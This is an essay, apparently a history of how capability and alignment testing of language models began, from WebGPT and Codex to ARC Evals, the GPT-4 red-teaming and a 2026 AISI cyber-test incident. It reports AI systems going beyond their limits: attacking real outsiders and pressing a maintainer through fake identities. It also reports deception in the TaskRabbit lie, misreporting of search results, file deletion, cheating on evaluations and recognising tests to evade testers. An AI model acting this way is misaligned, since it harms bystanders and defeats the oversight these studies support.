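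The WebGPT paper also reported a mild form of the behaviour described in its Wikipedia example. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their training encouraged the model to pick references that judges would find convincing, even if these gave an unfair picture of the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. The same reward also favours inventing a convincing source, though that is a very different act from choosing one.

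### Codex and the copied bugs

Five months before the WebGPT paper, OpenAI had tested whether its Codex model did as well as it could. Codex had learned to continue code the way its training data would, and much public code contains mistakes. If a programmer's file was full of errors, Codex might therefore add more, even if it could write the correct version.

Chen and colleagues called this misalignment and tried to define it in a way that an experiment could measure. A model is misaligned if it produces one output where the user would prefer another, and both of these are true:

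- the model is capable of the better output
- the model is capable of telling the two situations apart, meaning the one where the user wants the better output and the one where the user wants the worse.

They counted a hidden ability as present if better prompts or a little extra training could bring it out. A model that fails because it lacks the ability is only incompetent.

In the experiment, the prompts put sample code before a programming problem. In some prompts the samples were good, and in others they contained subtle bugs, such as an off-by-one count or a single wrong character. Code with bugs like these often runs without an error message but gives the wrong answer. Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy samples. Telling it to write correct code helped a little but did not eliminate the effect.

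The gap between a model's performance after good samples and after buggy ones grew with the size of the model. In an invented example, a small model solves 10% of the problems after good samples and 8% after buggy ones, while a large model solves 40% and 28%, so the gap grows from 2 points to 12. This trend can prove only so much. A model that solves only 10% of problems cannot lose more than 10 points, so some growth in the gap was to be expected as the models improved. The growth still isn't harmless, because it means a better model can hold back more.

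Another possible explanation was that the buggy samples left Codex unable to write good code. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because the training data contained plenty of poor code and such samples would not have been unusual.

They did not expect this kind of misalignment to cause significant harm in the models of 2021. But they warned that a much more capable model, trained to win users' approval, might write code that looked good even on careful inspection but did something harmful. They published their test data and hoped that measuring alignment would become standard practice in research on powerful models.

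So within half a year OpenAI had tested the propensity of a model that only wrote code and had built a model that acted on the web, but had not tested the second model's propensity. Six people co-wrote both papers. Nakano and colleagues credited Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with suggesting the WebGPT project. Both later worked at the Alignment Research Center, where ARC Evals began its work.

This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the fifth explanation. People at OpenAI had thought about what a model might do by itself, written down a mechanism, and in one case measured a small part of it. Neither paper led to a regular test of autonomy. Having the idea was evidently not enough to produce one, although only a few people knew of it, and most misuse studies still came from researchers who worked on propaganda.

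### Joining the two concerns in 2023

Shevlane and colleagues grouped risks differently in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, covering extreme harm from misuse and from misalignment together. They left out harm from models that do important work incompetently, because ordinary tests of accuracy already dealt with it. They also left out structural risks, because these depend heavily on factors outside the model. Five of the paper's 21 authors had also worked on the 2018 report, including Allan Dafoe, who had helped to define the structural category in 2019.

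In effect, they split the old category of accidents in two. They left the faulty dosage program with the ordinary tests and grouped the agent that breaks into a database with the fraudster.

Misuse by people and harmful action by the model itself are grouped together because they need the same ability. A model that can find and exploit a weakness in a network is dangerous whether a criminal directs it or it uses that skill unasked. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine such abilities, including cyberattacks, deception, acquiring weapons and planning over long periods. A few are more relevant to one of the two risks. For example, a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested would be little use to a poisoner, but it could help a misaligned model get past its testers.

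They proposed a simple rule for developers. A model counts as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. The logic is:

extreme harm = ability AND (a person who misuses it OR a propensity to use it harmfully)

If a model lacks a dangerous ability, neither people nor the model itself can use that ability to cause harm, so one negative result rules out both dangers, provided the testers have looked hard enough. If the model has the ability, the developer needs strong controls against misuse and good evidence about the model's propensity to use it harmfully on its own.

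Showing that a model will never misbehave is much harder than showing that it can do something, because a single success proves a capability but no number of clean runs rules out misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 incidents for an agent that handles a million tasks. This bound applies only to situations like those in the test.

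Shevlane and colleagues expected tests of alignment to be the hardest kind to build, because a model's statement that it has no objection to being shut down does not show what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also regards determining whether models will misbehave as significantly harder than determining what they can do.

They also warned that an evaluation could itself cause harm, because testers often have to expose the model to the outside world.

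### A misuse test that went wrong in 2026

AISI's cyber tests are meant to find out what models can do, including whether people could misuse them for attacks. In a July 2026 evaluation, AISI asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber work and left the agents with internet access to see the most they could do.

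AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had no part in the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

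Nobody asked for or directed the attack on outsiders. AISI attributed it mainly to the model's persistence with a difficult task. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up had led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but in others the agent exceeded its permitted limits even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it had not thought this necessary.

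AISI had also judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Nakano and colleagues had recommended in 2021 that the standard of proof for web access should rise with a model's abilities. AISI was careful and had far more experience of testing, but it still found this hard.

In the follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) experimented on the model's conduct by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. Just before the attack, they added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the test to the notes the model used to track its work. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the target.

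With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every observed run, but also adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

A questionnaire would therefore have been much more reassuring than the behaviour was, as Shevlane and colleagues had feared. But the replays can also mislead, because a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but this may be partly because it more often recognised that its alignment might be under test. Järviniemi and colleagues left an OpenAI model out of this part of the study because it was too aware of being in a simulation for the results to mean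 much.

The original incident is also limited evidence because it involved a small number of runs under unusual conditions, and AISI could not be certain when Mythos 5 was treating its targets as real. Mythos 5 often described them as simulated, usually based on poor reasoning.

Even someone who cares only about human attackers has to consider how a model behaves. A week before it discovered the incident, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the protected data by cheating, its score no longer measures the skill being tested.

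### Whether a test in 2020 would have found anything

One objection is that none of this applied to GPT-3. It would have failed task after task on an autonomy test in 2020, so researchers can't fairly be blamed for not running one.

There is good evidence for this besides METR's later estimate of a time horizon of a few seconds. Nakano and colleagues noted that a language model trained only on ordinary text could not use their browser at all, because it did not know the format of the commands. Codex, a year newer than GPT-3, did badly on chains of even very simple operations. Chen and colleagues built programming problems from a set of 13 basic instructions, such as changing a text to lower case or removing every third character. Each added instruction cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three. They observed that a human programmer who can handle two such steps should be able to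 handle any number.

If p is the success rate with one instruction and f is the factor, the success rate with k instructions is:

p ÷ f^(k − 1)

Suppose p is 60% (an invented figure). With ten instructions, Codex would succeed about once in 850 attempts if f is 2, and about once in 33,000 if f is 3. An agent that can see the result of each step and correct it would succeed more often than Codex, which had to write the whole program in one go. But an attack has more than ten steps, and most are harder than changing text to lower case.

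A test of propensity would have been even less informative. If GPT-3 had been given a chance to break into a computer and had not tried, the result would not have shown how it would behave once it had the ability. Under the definition Chen and colleagues used, a model's choice between two actions is evidence of its propensity only if it is capable of both.

The objection is weaker than it looks in one respect, because part of the failure in 2020 would have come from a lack of suitable training. GPT-3 could not use the browser until OpenAI trained it with about 6,000 human demonstrations. The best version, which wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted score, then did slightly better than the demonstrators. But looking up answers with a handful of commands is a narrow task in which mistakes matter little. To find out whether similar training could produce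 an attacker, somebody would have had to collect thousands of demonstrations of attacks, which would have been expensive and somewhat reckless.

The objection is right for 2020. It is much less convincing for December 2021, because by then OpenAI had a model that used the live web, a training method that might reward it for exploiting the web, and a written suggestion for a test. Adding a tripwire would have taken little work. OpenAI could have put an imitation encyclopedia with a working edit command inside the browser and checked whether the model ever altered a page and then cited it. If it never did, OpenAI could have told it to edit a page to see whether it was able to. WebGPT might well have failed to edit a page in either case, but OpenAI could have kept the imitation encyclopedia and tried it on the next model.

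## What was in place when the first catastrophic capability tests ran

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, two of the people who had suggested the WebGPT project, were working outside OpenAI by 2022, and Barnes had begun testing what language models could do by themselves. Unlike the Codex tests, this work led to a lasting programme. In each of the five explanations, testing was delayed because something was missing. Some of those things were still missing when Barnes began, so the start of her work is a check on all five.

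### The beginnings of ARC Evals

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. In early 2022, ARC had two research staff and did theoretical work on keeping future AI systems in line with human interests, according to its own *ARC is hiring!* ARC hired Barnes that year, and the testing project that became ARC Evals was largely separate from its theoretical work.

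Barnes ran the project and reported to Christiano. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also advised it. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists two grants to ARC, of $265,000 and $1,250,000. The smaller one dates from March 2022. The larger one followed in November and was to last two years, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022). Both were for general support rather than specifically for testing.

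The project was small and cheap. Barnes (2022), in *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*, advertised for three to ten contractors at $50 an hour, to join three or four people already doing the work. Barnes posted the advertisement on 19 July 2022, more than four months before ChatGPT came out. Ten contractors working the minimum of 20 hours a week for nine weeks would have cost:

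10 × 20 × 9 × $50 = $90,000

The contractors' job resembled running a text-based adventure game. A model tried to gain money and copy itself, and the contractors described what happened after each move. They also rated the model's moves and suggested better ones. Separately, they looked for steps that seemed both essential to gaining power and beyond any current model. They then challenged their own choices by looking for a way around each step, or for a prompt, extra training or a helper program that would get a model through it.

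### Why ARC tested for self-copying

Barnes (2023) explained the threat model behind this work in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*. Many routes to catastrophe seemed to include a stage in which a model spreads across the internet, gathers resources and becomes hard to shut down. The model might be running on stolen parameters, or a small program might be sending it requests that go unnoticed among those of millions of customers. A model that could not get through this stage was unlikely to manage the later ones.

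Barnes acknowledged that the test did not cover every danger. A model could be very bad at running a server and still help someone make a biological weapon, or push millions of users towards the same opinion. ARC wanted to work on such dangers too but did not have enough people.

By early 2023 the text game had become a test of a working agent. ARC Evals described a loop with these steps:

1. A program sends the model a prompt that describes a task and the available tools.
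2. The model writes out some reasoning and chooses an action, such as running a command on a server, using a web browser or giving part of the task to a new copy of itself.
3. If the action is safe and legal, the program carries it out and shows the model the result. If the action could hurt somebody or would take too long, a researcher makes up a realistic result instead.
4. The model chooses its next action.

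The researchers watched where the model got stuck and made small changes to the prompt to see whether it could then succeed.

Barnes showed how text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's best public models of the time, handled a small part of such a task. The model had to find where a code file used a certain term. It chose a sensible search command, which found nothing, and opened the empty results file. It then wrote that it had found some matches and summarized them. In other runs, the model deleted all the files on the server it was supposed to be using.

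Barnes thought that asking whether a language model could replicate itself would have made little sense a few years earlier. By the time of the first tests, a tester could report that a model completed the first three steps of the task and failed at the fourth.

### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says ARC investigated whether the model could earn money, set up copies of itself and protect itself against being shut down if it ran in a loop on a rented server, starting with a little money and an account for sending requests to a language model.

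ARC's tasks for GPT-4 included tricking a particular person into giving up a password, installing an open-source language model on a new server, making sensible plans, hiding traces of its activity, and hiring people online for simple jobs. The model was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources, and avoiding shutdown.

GPT-4's exchange with a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, became much better known than this result. The worker asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* later published the whole exchange, which was less impressive than the well-known excerpt.

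The task was to get an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. ARC had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher clicked and typed on the model's behalf and described each page to it. The model hired a worker, who created the account, but logging in required solving another CAPTCHA. The model planned to pass this one to a copy of itself, which could not have seen the image either. The researcher replaced that plan with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. After the model lied about its eyesight, the worker sent a solution, but the puzzle had expired by then.

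GPT-4 invented the disability without being told to, although the prompt had given it a fake name, Mary Brown, which implied that it should pose as a person. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 would deceive someone when a task seemed to call for it. Because GPT-4 needed help and still failed, the episode does little to show that it could carry out a plan alone.

ARC used a stricter method in the report Kinniment and colleagues published in 2023. Researchers no longer helped an agent that was stuck, though they still corrected faults in their own tools. They built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The easiest task was to find a password in a set of files. The hardest included improving a language model so that it could write longer texts.

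The researchers overrode refusals so that the test measured only capability, since a criminal with a stolen model could train it not to refuse. If a model wrote that it could not complete a task, a researcher changed this to a statement that it would make a plan, and let it continue.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One based on GPT-4 took more than a hundred actions trying to get a Harvard student's password, with the student's consent. It researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing copy of the university's login page, and got stuck signing up for a hosting service. The Claude agent had to make sure that the program running it would always restart. While testing its solution, it issued a command that would have permanently shut down that program if the program had been on the same machine.

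Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from being able to copy themselves and survive in the real world, but they did not think their tests could rule out this ability in the next generation of models.

ARC's result, published with GPT-4's release in March 2023, came from an earlier version of the model, which ARC had not been allowed to fine-tune. The final version could take in longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. Kinniment and colleagues later compared an early version with the released one, using the same tools, and the released version completed three more of the 12 tasks. ARC's test had therefore underestimated the released model's abilities, though not by enough to change the conclusion.

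Shevlane and colleagues report that ARC also ran its evaluation on Claude before the model's wider release. The 12-task results are for Claude version 1.3.

### Weapons experts and GPT-4

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, and it eventually worked with more than 50. Some specialised in chemistry, biological risks, nuclear risks or cybersecurity, and others in fairness, disinformation, law or education. OpenAI was therefore looking for both content harms and catastrophic capabilities in the same exercise.

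The weapons testers tested whether GPT-4 could supply information needed to develop, obtain or spread nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They researched the same questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines, and finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. GPT-4 could also comment on a user's plan for obtaining materials. But many of its answers were too vague to use or contained mistakes that would have delayed an attacker, especially when the testers asked for multi-step instructions. They could not get it to design a new biochemical substance.

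The cybersecurity testers found that GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities if the code was short enough, but was poor at writing exploits for them. It wrote realistic deceptive emails when given background on the target. It was less effective than existing tools at finding new vulnerabilities, much as Codex had been.

Another tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying molecules and checking suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the model found similar chemicals that were for sale. The tester tried to buy one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home.

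The comparison of GPT-4 with search engines has the basic design of an uplift test, but OpenAI did not publish the number of questions or the average time saved. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's information would be most useful to people without scientific training, but experts did the searching.

Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations spent about ten hours testing GPT-4. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023) reports that she wanted to know whether it was much more dangerous than Google and "didn't think it was that scary". John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who studies how to evaluate AI, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone who wanted a weapon of mass destruction. Critics of the MegaSyn experiment had similarly doubted that designing molecules was the biggest obstacle.

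OpenAI built tests of GPT-4 that gave numerical scores and could be repeated on each new version. They covered hate speech, advice on self-harm and other breaches of its content policy. OpenAI reported its findings on weapons in words rather than scores, like those on Codex two years earlier.

### Anthropic and the biosecurity experts

Anthropic spent more time on a single subject, biosecurity. It reported in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published on 26 July 2023, that it had spent more than 150 hours over the previous six months testing its model with leading biosecurity experts. They used a secure version without the monitoring that applied to ordinary customers.

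Before testing, the experts developed threat models that set out which information is dangerous, how somebody would combine it to do harm, and how accurately and how often the model would have to provide it. Anthropic also developed numerical tests with the experts' help, but kept the details secret.

Anthropic found that its models sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most of the areas it studied. Larger models did better. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with using the internet alone. It thought this effect was probably small but could become a real danger within two to three years.

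This was a judgement by well-informed people, not a measurement of uplift. Anthropic listed a comparison between a model and a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a small trial the company ran later. Novices with its latest model did somewhat better than those without, but even their best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

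The forecast has been fairly accurate about what developers would do. In July 2025, two years later, OpenAI treated a new product as highly capable in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes this as a precaution taken without definitive evidence. It is much less clear whether the danger itself emerged when predicted, because the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was inconclusive.

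### When each ingredient arrived

ARC was testing models by July 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting its experts the next month, so summer 2022 is a reasonable start date for catastrophic capability testing. The table lists paths to catastrophe and thresholds in separate rows because they arrived more than a year apart.

| Ingredient | When it arrived | Present in summer 2022? | Source for the date |
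|---|---|---|---|
| Capable models | GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 | Partly: models could attempt the tasks but failed most of them | OpenAI |
| A path to catastrophe | For self-copying, by July 2022; for biological weapons, early 2023 | Yes for self-copying; no published path for weapons | Barnes; Anthropic |
| Thresholds tied to decisions | September 2023 | No | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy |
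| People whose job was testing | 2022 | Yes, but only a handful | Barnes |
| Demand from governments | 21 July 2023 | No | Anthropic, on the White House commitments |
| An idea of harm that includes a model's own actions | By December 2021 | Yes | OpenAI's WebGPT paper |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. The White House commitments have an exact date, but models became capable gradually. Understanding AI gives METR's time horizons as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and four minutes for GPT-4, three doublings apart. Someone who thinks 30 seconds was enough for a useful test would date the arrival of capable models earlier. The date for biological weapons is when Anthropic's experts wrote their threat models, but specialists may have had unpublished ones for years.

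### What the dates rule out

Any ingredient in the table that was missing when testing started was not necessary for it to start, and any that was present earlier without leading to regular testing was not enough by itself.

The rule about necessity applies most clearly to government demand, which arrived a year after Barnes advertised for contractors.

No thresholds had been set either, but ARC was testing partly so that they could be set later. In its 2022 job advertisement, *Evaluations project ARC is hiring a researcher and a webdev*, ARC said it wanted measurements on which developers could base if-then commitments.

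Barnes had similar hopes for regulation. The plan was to write good standards, persuade friendly developers to adopt them, and then ask governments to make them compulsory. So the rule shows that testing could start before there were thresholds or government demand, but not that it could have started if nobody had expected either.

The tests also didn't require a dangerous model, because every model that ARC tested failed. This counts against the view that testing had to wait for a model that might pass. It doesn't show that ability was irrelevant, because the rule works best for things that are either present or absent, and ability is a matter of degree. Barnes could see from text-davinci-003's failure which steps were still too hard, whereas GPT-2 could not have taken the first one.

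The rule about sufficiency applies to three cases from 2021:

- **Codex:** OpenAI had the model, the security questions and people willing to test it, but no regular series of tests followed.
- **WebGPT:** OpenAI had published a path to harm with no human wrongdoer, but no regular test of autonomy followed.
- **MegaSyn:** A government laboratory's question about weapons led to an experiment, but not to a programme for testing language models.

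None of these ingredients was enough by itself, though each may have been an essential part of a combination.

The rule also misjudges ingredients that take time to have an effect. The advertisement for contractors came only seven months after the WebGPT paper, and Barnes and Christiano were involved in both. WebGPT may look like an idea that led nowhere only because the people who had it needed a few months to change jobs. Similarly, the MegaSyn commentary came out in 2022, the same year OpenAI recruited chemists to test GPT-4. OpenAI said it chose its subjects partly from risks that people had already observed in AI systems, but it didn't name MegaSyn as an example.

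### Other possible causes

The five explanations leave out some changes that happened at about the same time and could have started the testing themselves.

#### Safety researchers with their own organisations

In 2021 and 2022, people who worried about the long-term dangers of AI gained much more control over what they worked on. Christiano founded ARC, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Barnes moved from OpenAI to ARC. The first two developers to let ARC test their models were OpenAI, where Barnes and Christiano had worked, and Anthropic, where several of their former colleagues now worked. A group the developers didn't know would probably have had a harder time getting access to an unreleased model.

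This account fits the dates well and explains why ARC chose to test for self-copying, which had long worried these researchers and hardly anyone else. It overlaps with the explanation based on incentives, because people who start an organisation can decide what it rewards. But such researchers were already at OpenAI during the GPT-2 release, and Barnes was among those who worked on Codex. Their presence was not enough until 2022, when testing became the main job of a few of them.

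This explanation fits the weapons testing less well. Kahn came from foreign policy, and Anthropic's experts came from biosecurity. Safety researchers may have decided to invite them, but the threat models for weapons depended on knowledge from outside the AI safety community.

#### Philanthropic money

Open Philanthropy's first grant to ARC came four months before the advertisement for contractors, so it could have helped pay for them. ARC was a nonprofit with no product to sell, and without donors it might not have been able to hire anyone.

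Yet OpenAI could easily have spent $90,000 on contractors to do similar work on GPT-3. The grants help explain why an outside group did the testing, but lack of money doesn't explain why the developers hadn't done it before.

#### The shock of ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Gaulkin describes reactions to GPT-4 that ranged from ecstatic to horrified, and comparisons with the beginning of the nuclear age. By the end of that month, hundreds of people had signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful models.

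ARC and OpenAI had both begun in the summer of 2022, so the public's reaction cannot have started the practice. It could have influenced Anthropic's biosecurity project, which began around January 2023, and it very probably influenced the governments that took up the subject later that year. Barnes also noticed that people who had dismissed such worries as science fiction a few years earlier were doing so much less.

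OpenAI's staff had their own shock earlier, since they could use GPT-4 from August 2022. If that is why they recruited weapons experts, it supports the explanation that earlier models were too weak. OpenAI has given a different reason for part of the delay before GPT-4's release, saying it spent six months on safety work partly because it was afraid of speeding up a race between developers.

### Too few cases

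Six ingredients, each present or absent, give 2⁶, or 64, combinations. Adding the three other causes raises this to 2⁹, or 512. The record contains about six cases to compare with these combinations: Codex, WebGPT, MegaSyn, ARC's tests, the expert testing of GPT-4, and Anthropic's work on biology.

Of these cases, Codex in 2021 and GPT-4 in 2022 come closest to differing in only one respect, because OpenAI tested both for help with cyberattacks. But by 2022 OpenAI had a much stronger model, an outside group ready to test it and a larger business to protect. Nobody can tell from this pair which difference mattered, or whether all of them were necessary.

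Almost everything in the table arrived in the 26 months between July 2021, when OpenAI published the Codex paper, and September 2023, when Anthropic published its thresholds. The items arrived too close together for researchers to see what each one changed.

The cases are not independent either, since Barnes was involved in three of them. People interested in testing for dangerous capabilities held a one-day workshop in February 2023. Jade Leung, who co-organised it, was at OpenAI by the time Shevlane and colleagues published their paper that May. By then Google DeepMind was running its own tests, including a game in which a model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. Google DeepMind is not a separate case, because Shevlane, who had studied the GPT-2 release at Oxford, was now working there.
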